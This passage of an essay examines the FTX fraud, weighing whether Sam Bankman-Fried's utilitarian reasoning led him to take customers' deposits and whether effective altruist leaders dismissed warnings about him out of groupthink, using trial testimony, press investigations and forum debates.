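To test whether belief in the group's goodness made trustees careless, a researcher would need records of how they treated many donors, including honest ones. If the trustees asked just as few questions about strangers who offered similar sums, ordinary carelessness would explain their behavior better than faith in their own group would.

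## What the FTX case shows about motives and ignored warnings

Effective Ventures has not published records of that kind, so outsiders can't run the test on its trustees. The FTX case is the nearest substitute, because a criminal trial and years of reporting have made public much of what people said and did in private. It bears on two accusations, either of which could be true without the other. Sam Bankman-Fried may have stolen because he thought the good he would do with the money justified it, which would be ends-justify-means reasoning. And the movement's leaders may have dismissed warnings about him because they took a fellow altruist's goodness for granted, which would be closer to Janis's symptom.

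Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money and traded cryptocurrency, and Alameda Research, a trading firm that speculated with borrowed money. Alameda drew on FTX customers' deposits through a line of credit at the exchange, and by October 2022 it owed the customers nearly $14 billion. The next month, the news site CoinDesk published a leaked Alameda balance sheet, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them.

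### What Ellison told the jury

Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had dated Bankman-Fried on and off since 2018, testified for the prosecution in October 2023. She said he called himself a utilitarian and thought only maximising utility mattered morally, which she explained as the greatest good for the greatest number "of people or beings" (Weiss, 2023, *Caroline Ellison’s latest testimony included utilitarianism, Saudi money, Thai prostitutes*). She added that he knew how other utilitarians defended rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal", and thought those defences failed. If she was right, he had considered sophisticated consequentialism and rejected it.

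She also said that his view made her "more willing to do things like lie or steal over time" (Katersky, 2023, *Sam Bankman-Fried didn't think rules applied to him, ex-girlfriend says*). She said that when she joined Alameda, she would not have believed that she would one day send out false balance sheets or take customers' money.

This gradual slide resembles ethical fading. But Ellison testified that she thought taking the money was wrong while she was doing it, and that she lived in constant dread. She had noticed the ethical question, so her case doesn't fit Janis's symptom.

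Her testimony is the kind of evidence needed to support a charge of ends-justify-means reasoning. But she had pleaded guilty and agreed to cooperate, which gave her reason to please the prosecutors and to attribute her own conduct to someone else's ideas. Godoy and Cohen report in *Sam Bankman-Fried played by his own rules, Caroline Ellison testifies* that Bankman-Fried's lawyer had told jurors to ask whether cooperating witnesses were putting a sinister new interpretation on decisions they had agreed with at the time. Kaplan later sentenced her to two years in prison and Bankman-Fried to 25.

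Ellison also gave a simpler explanation for repaying loans with customers' money, telling the prosecutor she had continued because "Sam told me to". Bankman-Fried was her boss and at times her boyfriend, and people often do what a boss or partner tells them without any belief in utilitarianism.

The decisions she described also had fairly ordinary purposes, and an owner with no interest in charity might have made all of them to save his company. In June 2022 Alameda's lenders wanted their money back, and Bankman-Fried told her to repay them through the line of credit at FTX. She sent false balance sheets to lenders such as Genesis so that they wouldn't learn how much Alameda had taken from FTX's customers. She also described a bribe to Chinese officials to release about $1 billion of Alameda's money from frozen accounts. Katersky reported that the bribe was about $100 million, and Weiss reported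 $150 million.

Bankman-Fried's own statements, especially those he made before he had a defence to prepare, are better evidence of his motives than his efforts to keep Alameda alive. He may have wanted to save the company because he meant to give its profits away, but that explanation could make any such effort count as altruistic, so no evidence could count against it.

### His statements about risk and ethics

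In May 2012, as a student, Bankman-Fried discussed online whether a utilitarian should steal. He wrote that he could take people's money because he would spend it in a more utilitarian way than they would, but concluded that he shouldn't because this calculation left out the chance of going to jail. He thought stealing might sometimes be justified in the abstract but almost never in practice, because society punishes it so heavily. He still recommended being an act utilitarian, someone who judges each act by its own results.

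At 20, Bankman-Fried argued in an internet comment against stealing, mainly because thieves get caught. He was not planning a crime, but that reason weakens as the chance of detection falls, and ten years later he ran a company in which almost nobody could check what he did. The comment also supports Ellison on one important point, because he wrote it long before she had any motive to blame his philosophy.

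Bankman-Fried's best-known statement about risk comes from an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen in March 2022. Cowen asked him to imagine a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying this one. Bankman-Fried said he would play, provided the second Earth would double the value. Cowen asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing, and suggested that he would almost certainly end up with nothing. Bankman-Fried replied that he might instead end up with something enormously valuable.

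Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so a person who maximises expected value never has a reason to stop. After ten rounds the expected number is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22. But the chance that anything survives all ten is 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840, in which case there are 1,024 Earths.

The question was hypothetical, with stipulated odds, and many philosophers give strange answers to such questions without harming anybody. But Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried talked the same way in private, telling her he would be happy to toss a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as the world became more than twice as good on heads. Judge Lewis Kaplan, who presided over the trial, recalled that remark at sentencing.

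Bankman-Fried applied similar reasoning to money, arguing in a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours that altruists should take bigger financial risks than other people. Someone who spends his fortune on himself gets much less from the second billion than from the first, so he would be foolish to stake the first on a 51% chance of doubling it. But a donor's second billion may do almost as much good as the first, which would make the bet look favourable. Bankman-Fried's moral purpose therefore gave him a reason to take risks, so it doesn't really compete with his appetite for risk as an explanation.

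This argument supports a donor gambling with his own money, but FTX's customers had not agreed to the bet. To justify fraud this way, Bankman-Fried also had to think that their consent didn't matter enough. Ellison's testimony suggests that he did, since someone who gives no weight to rules against lying and stealing has little reason to ask for consent.

Sam Bankman-Fried's messages to Vox journalist Kelsey Piper make his motives harder to judge. In November 2022, a few days after FTX collapsed, she asked him whether the ethics had been mostly a front. He answered that this wasn't all of it, but it was a lot. He also described a "dumb game we woke Westerners play", in which people say the right things so that everyone will like them.

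Critics have read these messages as a confession that his altruism was fake. If it was, moral purpose can't have led him to steal, and he deceived the movement along with everyone else. But he may have been mocking conventional ethics, including rules about honesty, while still caring about the total amount of good in the world. That reading fits Ellison's testimony well. He also wrote the messages after he had lost his reputation, when he might have preferred to look cynical rather than deluded.

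In another private note, Bankman-Fried wrote that in many ways he didn't have a soul, and that there was a decent argument that his empathy was fake. Kahane and colleagues found that people who accept instrumental harm also tend to have psychopathic traits. An unusually cold person might therefore be drawn to strict utilitarianism and also find it easy to take other people's savings, without the utilitarianism causing the theft. His description of himself isn't a diagnosis, but this possibility makes it harder to blame utilitarianism for what he did.

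### The verdict and the appeals

At his trial, Bankman-Fried said he had made mistakes in running FTX but had never stolen funds. He did not argue that the ends had justified his actions. The jury convicted him on all seven counts in November 2023. It had to decide whether he had knowingly deceived people, but not what his motives were.

At the sentencing hearing in March 2024, Kaplan said that Bankman-Fried had known he was doing wrong but had placed "a very bad bet" that nobody would catch him, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*. This sounds like Bankman-Fried as a student in 2012, when he listed jail as the reason not to steal. It also describes most people who plan a crime for money, so it doesn't show that he had a moral theory in mind.

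Kaplan also found that he had repeatedly committed perjury on the witness stand. Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026) reports that Kaplan cited losses of about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. Because of the perjury finding, Bankman-Fried's statements about his own motives are weak evidence, whether he professes altruism or disavows it.

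Since then he has lost twice in court. Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026) reports that Kaplan refused him a new trial in April 2026. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June. He applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). He petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 September, and the government has until 16 November to respond, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026).

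Bankman-Fried's main argument is that nobody needed to lose anything. The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026) quotes the claim in his petition that there were "always more than enough assets available to repay customers". Customers have since got their money back with interest. He complains that the trial court let prosecutors talk about large losses but stopped him from showing that FTX could cover them.

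White notes in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* that some of FTX's investments, especially its stake in the AI company Anthropic, did very well after the exchange collapsed and helped repay customers. But the bankruptcy court valued customers' cryptocurrency at its November 2022 price, so those who had held bitcoin missed its large rise afterward.

The appeals court thought the investments were irrelevant to whether he had committed fraud. It relied on a 2025 Supreme Court decision, *Kousisis v. United States*, which held that a person who lies to get someone's money commits fraud even if he doesn't intend to cause the victim a financial loss. FTX's customers were therefore victims as soon as he moved their deposits to Alameda, even if he sincerely expected to return them.

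The court was applying a rule of law, but its reasoning also works in ethics. A thief who bets stolen money on a horse, wins and pays it back has still exposed the owner to a risk she never accepted. A strict act utilitarian can't easily explain why this is wrong, since the final result was fine. He can say the bet was bad on the information available, but then he would have to approve of one that was good on that information. If the Supreme Court orders another trial, jurors may hear more about FTX's assets, but they probably won't learn much more about why Bankman-Fried took the deposits.

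### Ambition, disorder and self-deception

Ambition explains much of Bankman-Fried's conduct without any appeal to philosophy. Ellison testified that he gave himself a 5% chance of becoming president of the United States. Prosecutors said he used customers' money to buy property and to give more than $100 million to American political campaigns. He also told Ellison that his messy hair and cheap clothes were "very valuable" to his image, so he cared what people thought of him.

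In less than nine months of 2022, the FTX Future Fund gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes, about 2% of the $8 billion that customers lost. A patient donor would also keep his money in a growing business and give it away later, so the small share is weaker evidence of selfishness than it looks. A utilitarian might also want to be president, but the luxury property in the Bahamas is harder to explain on utilitarian grounds.

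Disorder is another possible explanation. Naia Bouscal, a former software engineer at Alameda, recalled that even in early 2018 the firm didn't know how much money it had, and that Bankman-Fried made no distinction between its own capital and its trading capital. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy, told Congress he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls. Bad bookkeeping could explain how customers' deposits first ended up in the wrong place, but not the false balance sheets, because someone has to know roughly what the truth is to hide it from lenders.

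William MacAskill offered a different account in a 2024 podcast interview. He had read *Why They Do It*, a study of white-collar criminals by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, and took from it that fraudsters usually act thoughtlessly and don't see what they are doing as fraud. On his reading, most are not obviously bad people, and most don't carefully weigh the gains against the risk of prison. He favoured better oversight as the remedy.

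If this is right about FTX, Bankman-Fried never saw the transfers as theft, so he was not reasoning that the ends justified the means. His case would be much closer to ethical fading and to Janis's symptom. Confidence in his own good intentions might even have helped keep him from recognizing the theft.

But the evidence doesn't fit MacAskill's suggestion very well. Ellison and the other two insiders who pleaded guilty said they had known what they were doing was wrong. She also testified that Bankman-Fried warned her to put nothing on Slack, the company's messaging system, that they wouldn't be comfortable seeing in The New York Times. People don't usually take that kind of care when they think they're doing nothing wrong. Kaplan, who heard all the testimony, thought Bankman-Fried knew it was wrong. Thoughtlessness may still describe the beginning, in 2019 or so, better than it describes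 the cover-up in 2022.

MacAskill also had a personal interest in the question, so his explanation needs the same scrutiny as Ellison's. He had introduced Bankman-Fried to earning to give and has spent his career promoting the ideas that critics blame. He may still be right, and he was summarising someone else's research.

The evidence suggests that Bankman-Fried's moral theory removed an obstacle to taking the money. Under that theory, lying and stealing were not wrong in themselves, and very large risks were worth taking. There is much less evidence that he took the money because of the good it would do. His immediate reason in 2022 was that his companies would otherwise have failed, and he plainly enjoyed power. With an ordinary respect for other people's property, he might have gone bankrupt honestly in June. But someone equally ambitious might have done what he did without any philosophy,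 as plenty of earlier fraudsters had.

### The dispute at Alameda

Whether others should have seen it coming depends on what they had heard. Bankman-Fried was an insider well before he was rich. By May 2017, 80,000 Hours listed him as one of four donors who had given it more than £100,000, when it had received only a little over £1 million in total since its founding. He also sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism and worked there briefly.

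In autumn 2017, Bankman-Fried founded Alameda with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. TIME's March 2023 investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, describes the firm as an effective altruist project from the start. The founders planned to donate half the profits, and nearly all the early staff were effective altruists. The first backers were effective altruists too. Luke Ding invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent cryptocurrency worth $110 million.

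The founders fell out within months. Some colleagues found that Bankman-Fried had taken dangerous shortcuts and hidden them. Early executives believed he had agreed to hold 40% of the firm, but he had registered himself as its only owner. Three former employees told TIME that he had inappropriate relationships with subordinates.

In early April 2018, four executives called Sam Bankman-Fried to a conference room in Berkeley. In a document they had prepared, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. They wrote that he "will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". They offered to buy him out if he resigned, and threatened to leave if he didn't. He listened in silence and walked out. The next day he refused, and the four executives left along with about half of the 30 employees.

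Mac Aulay and others warned at least three prominent people in the weeks before this meeting and the months after it, according to four of TIME's sources. The three were MacAskill, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later ran the FTX Future Fund. Mac Aulay told them, the sources said, about Bankman-Fried's dishonesty, his taking full ownership of the firm, and his relationships with staff.

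None of the people who gave these warnings claims to have reported a specific crime or foreseen a fraud on this scale. They couldn't have reported the later fraud, because FTX did not exist until the spring of 2019. Those who quit Alameda in 2018 knew about Bankman-Fried's character, but as a former employee writes in *some comments on the recent ftx time article*, they had no first-hand knowledge of the improper dealings between Alameda and FTX.

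A calculation with invented figures shows how useful such knowledge might be. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 cryptocurrency founders will commit a major fraud, and that former colleagues make complaints this serious about 80% of the future fraudsters and 10% of the honest founders. Then 16 fraudsters and 98 honest founders will have attracted complaints, so a founder with such complaints has a 14% chance of being a fraudster (16 ÷ 114), compared with 2% for founders overall. That is enough reason to ask for audited accounts before taking his money and to hesitate before telling other people to trust him, though not nearly enough to denounce him.

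### What the leaders did with the warnings

TIME's sources said leaders played the complaints down, treated them as typical start-up quarrels, or dismissed them as one person's word against another's. In emails TIME reviewed, a senior member of the movement wrote that MacAskill had called the concerns "rumor". Bouscal remembered waiting with Mac Aulay at Stockholm airport in late 2018 during a phone call with MacAskill. She thought he took Bankman-Fried's side and "basically threatened" her friend.

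Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* reports that the Centre's trustees discussed the matter but took no action. TIME reports that MacAskill helped conduct an internal inquiry about the Centre and Alameda in 2019. Bankman-Fried left the board that year. The debate and the inquiry are some evidence against Janis's symptom, because people who took Bankman-Fried's goodness for granted would not have debated it or looked into it. But the inquiry was a weak safeguard, because MacAskill was Bankman-Fried's friend.

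When TIME asked leaders for their side, MacAskill and Beckstead said little, citing a continuing investigation, and Karnofsky didn't answer its questions. Karnofsky has since said that he heard from some of those who left and could see reasons to worry about low-integrity behaviour. He didn't think he knew enough to expect what happened or to denounce Bankman-Fried publicly, though he finds some of this regrettable in hindsight.

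In April 2024, MacAskill said that he had learned of the dispute only afterwards and that the complaints were about bad management and excessive risk. He had asked one of Alameda's investors whether Bankman-Fried should leave the Centre's board, and the investor saw no need. In mid-2019 the Centre began to reform its board and Bankman-Fried agreed to step down. MacAskill also said that Mac Aulay did not think he had meant to intimidate her.

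These accounts conflict on when MacAskill heard the warnings and whether anyone told him about dishonesty. TIME relied on several people and some documents, but most of its sources were anonymous, and Bouscal was a close friend and former partner of Mac Aulay. MacAskill was recalling events from six years earlier in which he had a strong stake. From the public evidence, it seems likely that somebody told him about more than bad management, though the exact words are unknown.

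MacAskill's later endorsements of Bankman-Fried are easier to establish. In 2022 he described himself on the 80,000 Hours podcast as "remarkably aligned with Sam". That year he also texted Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter, to offer an introduction to Bankman-Fried. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied "Very much so!" and added that Bankman-Fried was very dedicated to making humanity's long-term future go well.

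That reply is perhaps the clearest example of the symptom in the affair. Musk had asked whether the man was trustworthy, and MacAskill offered Bankman-Fried's devotion to the cause as evidence. People can be devoted to a cause and still be dishonest, as half of Alameda's staff had concluded four years earlier. But a two-line text message is weak evidence of how someone thinks, and MacAskill may have mentioned the long-term future only because he thought it would appeal to Musk, who shares that interest.

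In July 2022, according to The New Yorker, someone also warned a private Slack group of the movement's leaders that a person in government was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime. The sender said they were sharing this because Bankman-Fried's reputation was closely tied to the movement's, which made him "a major PR vulnerability". A member of the group remembered surprisingly little response beyond thanks. MacAskill said he did not recall seeing the message.

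The writer deserves credit for a good warning, but presented a possible crime as a risk to the movement's image and didn't mention possible victims. Schlesinger's memoranda about the Bay of Pigs had the same emphasis. The writer may have chosen the argument most likely to get busy people's attention, so the wording doesn't prove that nobody cared about FTX's customers.

### Shared values, friendship or money

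Shared values can't explain why the leaders trusted Bankman-Fried over his accusers, because the accusers shared those values too and so had an equal claim to be believed. Mac Aulay had run the Centre for Effective Altruism, and most of those who walked out had joined Alameda to fund the same causes.

The most obvious possible explanation for the ignored warnings is money. One person who had worked closely with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he hadn't been so rich, and called it greed "with a philosopher twist". In 2022 the Future Fund gave about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill. This could have affected his judgement even if he gained nothing personally, because anybody who runs a charity wants its largest donor to be honest.

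He and Bankman-Fried had also been friends since 2013, and some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of office politics at the Centre. These things also happen in organisations with no moral mission, and a university or an opera house might treat a generous old friend the same way.

The mission could still have made leaders more likely to ignore the warnings. If they believed that each million dollars might help save humanity, losing a donor would have meant more to them than a smaller budget. TIME suggests that they faced a choice between a donor with questionable ethics and the chance to do enormous good. Choosing the donor for that reason would be ends-justify-means reasoning, but TIME doesn't quote anyone who made the argument, and no public document shows a leader saying that Bankman-Fried was probably dishonest but worth backing anyway. Such a document would considerably strengthen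 the case that leaders reasoned this way.

Some people kept their doubts to themselves. An early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement discouraged people who wanted to work in it from speaking against him. Another person recalled his message as "I could destroy you", because MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him over his critics. These people stayed silent because they feared for their careers, which is not the kind of silence Janis described.

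### What the investigations covered

In December 2022, Effective Ventures commissioned the American law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz held dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. It finished in September 2023, and the charity announced the result that December. Mintz found no evidence that any employee, trustee or project leader at Effective Ventures had known about the criminal fraud. The legal fees for this and related work exceeded $750,000.

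The finding is important because a well-resourced search found no accomplices. It matches what the early Alameda staff say, and even severe critics of the leaders accept it. But it only concerns knowledge of the fraud, and a trustee could have ignored every warning about Bankman-Fried's honesty without knowing anything about FTX's accounts.

Effective Ventures has not published the details and doesn't plan to. It says publishing them could expose people who spoke in confidence and waive legal protections. The charity had a good legal reason for caution, because it faced claims from FTX's bankruptcy estate, which its British and American halves both later settled. Without the details, outsiders can't tell whether Mintz asked what the leaders had heard in 2018 or, if it did, what it learned.

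The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, held a separate inquiry into the British half. It found no major problems in practice, though it thought some of the charity's processes could have been better, and it noted that the charity had strengthened its finance and legal teams. A charity regulator examines whether trustees protected the charity's money and managed conflicts of interest, and has no particular reason to consider whether a philosopher should have vouched for a friend.

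Other facts about Effective Ventures also suggest ordinary carelessness. Before the collapse it had no chief executive, and its trustees tried to run about a dozen projects between them. It had a policy on checking donors, but it is unclear how much effort anyone put into it. In 2022 some of its projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. Two trustees, Beckstead and MacAskill, also held positions at that foundation. A board this overstretched would probably have asked few questions even about a donation from a stranger.

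Rebecca Kagan resigned from the American board in 2023. She wrote the next year that she had left because of significant disagreements with the board and the movement's leaders over their conduct before and after the collapse. In her view, some leaders ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, then promoted him as a good person, tied the movement to FTX, and showed no interest in reforms or investigations once the fraud came out. She called for an external inquiry with public results.

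Kagan witnessed part of this, so her criticism carries more weight than an outsider's. Joining the leaders' critics did her some harm, and nobody has suggested an obvious motive for her to exaggerate. But she hasn't published the evidence behind her claims, and other trustees who left gave different reasons, such as exhaustion. Her account of what happened after the collapse is probably better informed than her account of 2018.

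In July 2024 a long post on the movement's forum took up her call. It listed places where leaders' statements differed from press reports, including MacAskill's account of the complaints and the silence about the Slack warning. The writer thought it extremely unlikely that any leader knew of the fraud or should have foreseen it, but wanted an independent investigator to establish who had known what about Bankman-Fried's character. Without such an inquiry, nobody can say whether the leaders weighed the warnings carefully and got it wrong or hardly weighed them at all, and so whether they showed the symptom Janis described.

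### The investors who were also deceived

Defenders of the movement often point out that professional investors missed the fraud too. Temasek, the Singaporean state investment company, spent about eight months examining FTX and lost $275 million. The venture capital firm Sequoia lost more than $200 million. Both firms had accountants, access to FTX's executives and a strong financial reason to detect fraud. Their losses show that people could mistakenly trust Bankman-Fried without seeing him as a fellow altruist.

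The comparison is convincing on the fraud itself. If Temasek couldn't find the missing deposits, a few philosophers couldn't reasonably be expected to. The chief executive of Effective Ventures US has said that even the stricter donor checks it adopted later would probably have missed a fraud like this, and that only an expert audit would have caught it.

Investors and charities lose different things when a company turns out to be a fraud. Suppose an investor expects to triple his money if FTX is honest, and thinks there is a 25% chance that it is a fraud and he will lose everything. On average he still gets back 2.25 times what he put in (0.75 × 3), and losing money to a fraud costs him no more than losing it to a bad business, so he has little reason to investigate closely. A charity that has publicly praised a fraudster loses some of its reputation and may also have to return his gifts.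 Charities that had praised Sam Bankman-Fried therefore had more reason to care about his character than investors such as Temasek did, though they were less able to check FTX's books.

The leaders also had information that investors may well have lacked, because several people who had worked with Bankman-Fried had told them he was dishonest. Somebody at Sequoia could have called Mac Aulay, but there is no sign that anyone did. The investors' failure to discover the fraud therefore excuses the leaders for missing it too, but does much less to excuse them for recommending Bankman-Fried.

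Bankman-Fried's moral reputation may also have helped deceive investors. In September 2022 Sequoia published a long, admiring profile of him on its website that centered on his plan to give away his fortune. FTX's advertisements also promoted his altruism, pairing his photograph with a line about wanting to make the biggest global impact for good. Even investors who weren't altruists could assume that a man who slept on a beanbag and promised to give away billions was unlikely to steal. MacAskill and the Centre for Effective Altruism had helped him build that reputation, and unlike Sequoia's partners, they had heard from people who doubted that he deserved it.

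## The debate after FTX over whether moral confidence was to blame

On 12 November 2022, the day after FTX filed for bankruptcy, MacAskill wrote that FTX owed part of its goodwill to ideas he had spent his career promoting, and that if this goodwill had "laundered fraud", he was ashamed. *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael, 2023) reprints some of his statement.

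Effective altruists and their critics argued for years afterward about whether moral confidence contributed to the fraud. It might have made Bankman-Fried feel he was allowed to steal, or made the people around him less likely to notice what he was like. Critics often treated these two claims as one, and some effective altruists rejected both.

### Condemnation from inside the movement

MacAskill thought that anyone at FTX who had deceived customers had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He said members had stressed honesty and common-sense moral limits for years, and cited warnings that he, Ord, Karnofsky and the Centre for Effective Altruism had published before the collapse. He concluded that Bankman-Fried must have thought he was above those standards.

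The dates of those warnings support him. But Bankman-Fried kept the movement's principle of doing as much good as possible and dropped the limits on it. Ellison testified that he knew the usual utilitarian arguments for those limits and thought they failed. Most of the movement's published arguments for honesty were of that kind, so he could reject them and still consider himself a good effective altruist.

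Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours went further in *My reaction to FTX*, writing that no plausible ethics permitted what FTX's leaders had apparently done. He pointed out that depositors had nothing to gain from the company's bets and could lose their savings, which is a good reason to call the bets unfair. But a strict act utilitarian cares only about total welfare, not about who bears the losses, so Wiblin's claim holds only if strict act utilitarianism isn't a plausible ethics.

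MacAskill also conceded a point against his own side. He had known that people inside and outside the movement worried that someone might misuse its ideas, but he had thought this speculative and unlikely. "I was probably wrong", he wrote. He had at least considered the danger, which a person with Janis's symptom would not have done, but he doesn't seem to have connected it with the donor he was recommending to Elon Musk.

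The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had condemned the fraud two days earlier, in a forum post titled *We must be very clear* (2022). He described himself as about as hardcore a total utilitarian as possible, but still called fraud for the cause "basically unacceptable". He gave Yudkowsky's argument about corrupted hardware, and added that a person known never to commit fraud is much easier to cooperate with.

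He also mentioned the unilateralist's curse. When several people could each take the same drastic step, the one who most overestimates its value takes it. Suppose ten people independently consider a harmful scheme, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). So a person who is alone in favour of a fraud should suspect that he is mistaken.

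One reader replied that the advantages of committing to honesty surely weren't infinite, and that a few billion dollars was quite a lot. Lukas Gloor answered that the advantages only had to be greater than those of staying flexible, across all the situations a person expects to face, and he thought they were. He also thought nobody could realistically be sure enough of escaping detection to risk the whole movement's reputation.

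Some members found the condemnations of fraud too sweeping to believe. Under a statement by the leaders of Rethink Priorities, one commenter recalled discussing with prominent effective altruists whether to lie to Nazi officials to protect Jews in hiding. The same people now said that they "unequivocally condemn all fraud", and the commenter felt "gaslit". According to the commenter, nobody they had worked with in the movement had held that view a month earlier.

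This testimony is useful because it suggests that some leaders' public statements were firmer than their private views. It isn't very damning, since nearly everyone would lie to the Nazis, and the commenter agreed that almost all fraud is bad. But a member who thinks fraud is acceptable in rare cases still needs a way to recognise them, and Bankman-Fried may have thought he had found one.

Others pointed out that condemning fraud required no sacrifice once FTX had no more money to give. When a founder promised in a comment on Hubinger's post never to commit fraud, Gloor remarked that anyone planning a fraud would say the same. As a harder test, Devin Kalish asked whether the movement would turn down the money if Bankman-Fried somehow made another few billion.

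Some recipients did give up money. Paul Christiano announced within days that his Alignment Research Center would return its $1.25 million FTX Foundation grant to the customers or creditors. He reported that the centre had returned the money to the bankruptcy estate in November 2023. He admitted that the decision was easy because the centre had spent little of the grant and had other supporters, but returning the money is still better evidence of its principles than a statement would have been.

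One critic replied to MacAskill, complaining that he had expressed outrage before explaining his own role. The critic sympathised with his feeling of betrayal but wanted to know why he had connected Bankman-Fried with Musk and whom he had consulted. Months later the critic added that the questions were still valid but the tone had been too hostile and overconfident. MacAskill gave a fuller account in April 2024, about 17 months after his original statement. He had legal reasons to say little in between, but readers had to judge his claim about abandoned principles without knowing how he had applied them himself.

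His claim would be much stronger if private messages from before November 2022 showed that leaders had turned down a useful donation, or warned a colleague against one, because they doubted the donor's honesty. Bankman-Fried could easily have ignored principles that people published but did not act on.

### Whether maximising ideas invite such conduct

Outside critics were more inclined to blame the ideas. Alice Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, traces the danger to the view that every additional happy life makes the world better. On that view, a tiny reduction in extinction risk becomes a huge moral achievement that would justify "almost any means, however seemingly callous or appalling". She grants that many longtermists oppose violence, but thinks they offer few safeguards against reasoning like a dictator. Crary (2024) repeats the comparison with twentieth-century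 dictators who used an imagined utopia to excuse atrocities.

This is a claim that the theory gives permission, and the obvious reply is that Greaves and MacAskill exempt serious side constraints. Crary cites their paper in a footnote but doesn't discuss the exemption. Carmichael lists the encouragement of harmful means first among seven common criticisms, and notes that effective altruists recognise constraints such as "do no harm" and don't rely only on utilitarianism. The exemption makes Crary's conclusion too strong, but it has gaps, especially for lesser dishonesty, so her worry about safeguards is reasonable.

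She has little interest in the fraud, which she calls "a sideshow to the main event". Her larger complaint is that longtermists never question the economic system that made their donors rich, and so encourage those donors to see themselves as the world's saviours. She accepts that many of them are sincere. She is accusing them of blindness, and the charge would apply equally to donors who had broken no law. But plenty of universities and museums also accept large gifts without asking how the donor's industry affects the world, so longtermism may not be needed to explain the blindness.

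Jonathan Anomaly uses the word "groupthink" in *The high priests of effective altruism*. He considers the original idea of effective altruism harmless because it asks only that charities pass a cost-benefit test. But he thinks effective altruists have since become like the priests in Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morals*, gatekeepers of the truth who manipulate society. His complaint is mainly about who gets to define goodness. To support it, a critic would have to find members who lost standing for disagreeing about what was good. The complaint doesn't depend on whether Bankman-Fried ever calculated that theft was worthwhile.

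The philosopher Leif Wenar (2024) sees the founders as closer to Bankman-Fried. He argues that the real difference is that Bankman-Fried now faces accountability, which the founders have always struggled to escape. Wenar has a point, because Effective Ventures has never published its findings about what its leaders had heard. But recommending a dishonest friend is a much smaller wrong than taking customers' deposits, as Bankman-Fried did, and Mintz found no evidence that anybody at Effective Ventures knew he was doing it.

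Forum members argued about the ideas more directly. One wrote that anything becomes justifiable once people think the ends justify the means. Another replied that utilitarians accept only means that the ends really do justify, and that one fraudster is far from enough to show that utilitarians commit more fraud than other people. A third suspected that the dangerous traits were taking high stakes seriously, not minding risk, and willingness to defy common sense. Utilitarians often have these traits, but their theory may not be the cause.

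Commenters on *My updates after FTX* had much the same argument. One blamed Bankman-Fried's ambition and callousness, but admitted that they might just be a proud utilitarian getting defensive. The post's writer also thought personality was the main cause, but didn't think it was a big leap from confidence in maximising a single value to dangerous behaviour.

Another member described how maximising could excuse harm without appealing to the far future. Effective altruists may assume that their own money buys a year of healthy life for about $100, the rough rate for the charities GiveWell recommends. The American government is willing to pay about $100,000 for the same benefit. Anyone who applies the low price to the movement's money and the high price to everyone else's will think a dollar does a thousand times more good when the movement spends it.

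Under this accounting, the FTX fraud would seem to have done 20 times as much good as harm, an alarming result. Customers' losses of $8 billion would count as 80,000 years of healthy life lost. The $160 million that the Future Fund gave away would count as 1.6 million years gained, if it had gone to charities as effective as those GiveWell recommends.

The calculation leaves out the damage to the movement and to wider trust, and a government's spending threshold is a poor measure of what people suffer when someone takes their savings. The member was asking for a better way to weigh harms to outsiders, not defending fraud. The example matters because it uses ordinary charity figures that many members would accept. To show that such reasoning influenced FTX, a critic would need notes or messages in which somebody there compared the customers' losses with the grants.

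Maximising ideas may also have misled the people watching Bankman-Fried. One forum writer observed that outsiders might have taken the gambling, the move to the Bahamas and the lax management as warning signs, while effective altruists saw an altruist taking large, unconventional risks for a good purpose. If that is right, members could have missed the signs because they expected good people to behave oddly, even if they didn't believe their own group was good. But Sequoia's partners overlooked the same signs, and they had other reasons to like an unconventional founder.

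### Governance, donors and deference

Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher then studying at Oxford, had criticised the movement's leaders before the collapse. In Vox's *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), she blamed effective altruists for failing to build institutions in which they could be "wrong safely", not for misjudging Bankman-Fried. She denied that longtermism or too much utilitarianism was the root of the problem.

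In February 2022, Cremer spent an hour in MacAskill's office proposing changes, including reporting conflicts of interest, protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, finding donors outside the movement and giving more people a say over grants. MacAskill told her that leaders had a range of opinions, and nothing came of the meeting. Cremer thinks some of the measures would have exposed the warning signs around Bankman-Fried and made the movement less dependent on him.

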